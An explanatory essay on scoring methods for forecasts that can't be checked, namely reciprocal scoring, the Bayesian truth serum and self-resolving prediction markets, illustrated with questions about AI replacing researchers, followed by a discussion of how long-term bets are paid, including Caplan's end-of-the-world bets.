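Private information is a bigger problem for AI research. An employee who knows that her company has already replaced its researchers should still answer 20% if she expects the other group's median to be 20%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because somebody else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But the chance that an entire team of outsiders will miss a company secret may be close to 100%.

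Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, using ten questions whose answers soon became known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. On the main measure, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under Brier scoring, and both groups beat people who were not rewarded for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the full range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse. Lehmann notes that participants were predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, not those of a group like their own. They could reasonably treat the panel as a good guide to the truth, so they had more reason to answer honestly than they would in the method's usual form. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, where forecasts can't be checked against known answers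 in this way. But if both groups of forecasters believe the same false announcement, their medians will agree and everyone will score well.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. If x is the share of people who gave an answer and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted, the answer earns

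score = ln(x ÷ y)

Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether any company has an AI that could replace one of them. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each researcher who says yes scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and each who says no scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. They also get a separate score for how accurately they predicted the split.

The method assumes that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common. It also requires many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and expect each other to be honest. Lehmann reports that people's starting beliefs often differ greatly, and that respondents can earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers as by answering honestly.

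Most experiments on the truth serum simply told participants that honesty would pay, without explaining the formula. In one that Lehmann describes, people with an imaginary choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to donate real money gave 44%. Among those who were told that honesty would pay, the figure was 47%. This is good evidence that the instruction works, but not that the formula does. The formula also can't correct an honest mistake. If a misleading company report persuades 40 of the 100 researchers, those 40 will earn the higher score for sincerely giving the wrong answer.

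Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles on its own last forecast. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one. If a forecaster moves the probability of YES from p to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

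r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

With payments scaled by $100, someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 40% gains about $11 if the market ends at 60% and loses about $7 if it ends at 20%.

People who forecast near the end get the flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster. For example, a market might have a 4% chance of closing after each forecast and pay the flat fee to the last five people. It would average 25 participants, and each would have about an 18% chance of getting the flat fee.

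Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, honesty is a person's best strategy, provided that enough people with new information forecast later. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that, if the true answer were known, one person's information would not help predict another's. If everybody repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing, which removes one reason to coordinate on an uninformative answer. But Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on real people.

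Forecasters who read the same company blog post do not have independent information. Suppose a false announcement has pushed the market to 70%, and a sceptic lowers it to 40%. If later forecasters believe the announcement and the market ends at 80%, she loses about $31 even though she was right to doubt it.

These methods only determine how much to pay people for their forecasts, not whether an AI replaced a researcher, so they cannot settle a bet between two people. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, does not yet recommend them for practical use, because the evidence is weak and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Reciprocal scoring is the easiest of the three to explain and has the most direct evidence of accuracy, so it is the best candidate for a question that will probably never be resolved.

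### Paying the winner

A bet that takes three years to settle ties up the stakes for that long. At 4% interest, $1,000 would grow to about $1,125 in that time, so two people who each put $1,000 into an account that pays no interest each give up about $125 in interest. The same effect lowers prices on prediction markets that pay no interest. A share certain to pay a dollar in three years is worth only 89 cents today, so a price of 89 cents could mean that traders have no doubt about the outcome.

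The parties to the growth bet pay only at the end, and they adjust the stakes for inflation so that the payout keeps its value. If MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 will go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

A bet can't be paid out at the end if the winner might be dead by then. In January 2017, Caplan bet the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here (Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). The terms avoid most arguments over what "ended" means, because Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If Caplan dies first, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs.

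The bet is hard to read as a forecast. Suppose Yudkowsky could earn 3% a year after inflation on the $100, which would give him about $147 by 2030. He should then expect to come out ahead if he thinks the chance of the world ending is above 27%, because his expected repayment would be less than $147. But if he could borrow at 3%, an ordinary loan would be better for him at any probability, because he would owe about $147 instead of $200 and would not have to repay either if the world ended. Caplan sees the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

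In 2026 Caplan made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, paying $250 in return for a promised $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the money in under four years means an interest rate of more than 18% a year. If savings earn 3%, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of the world ending at about 44% or more.

Caplan argues that people who expect AI to end the world should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claims to. But someone who isn't certain has to set aside enough money to repay the debt, and can't spend that money on enjoying themselves. If the end came quickly, they might not have time to spend what they borrowed. Refusing to bet on the end of the world in this way is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own forecast.

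A bet on whether AI can replace researchers doesn't normally need advance payment, because both bettors should be alive to collect. The money could still be worth more to one than the other. A researcher who bets on YES would win just as her salary came under threat, so she might accept poor odds as insurance. An investor with shares in AI companies might bet on NO for the same reason.

If two people want a bet with payment in advance, they should agree how a percentage resolution affects the repayment. For example, if one person pays $100 at the start and is owed $200 on a NO, a resolution of 20% would mean the other repays 80% of the $200, or $160.
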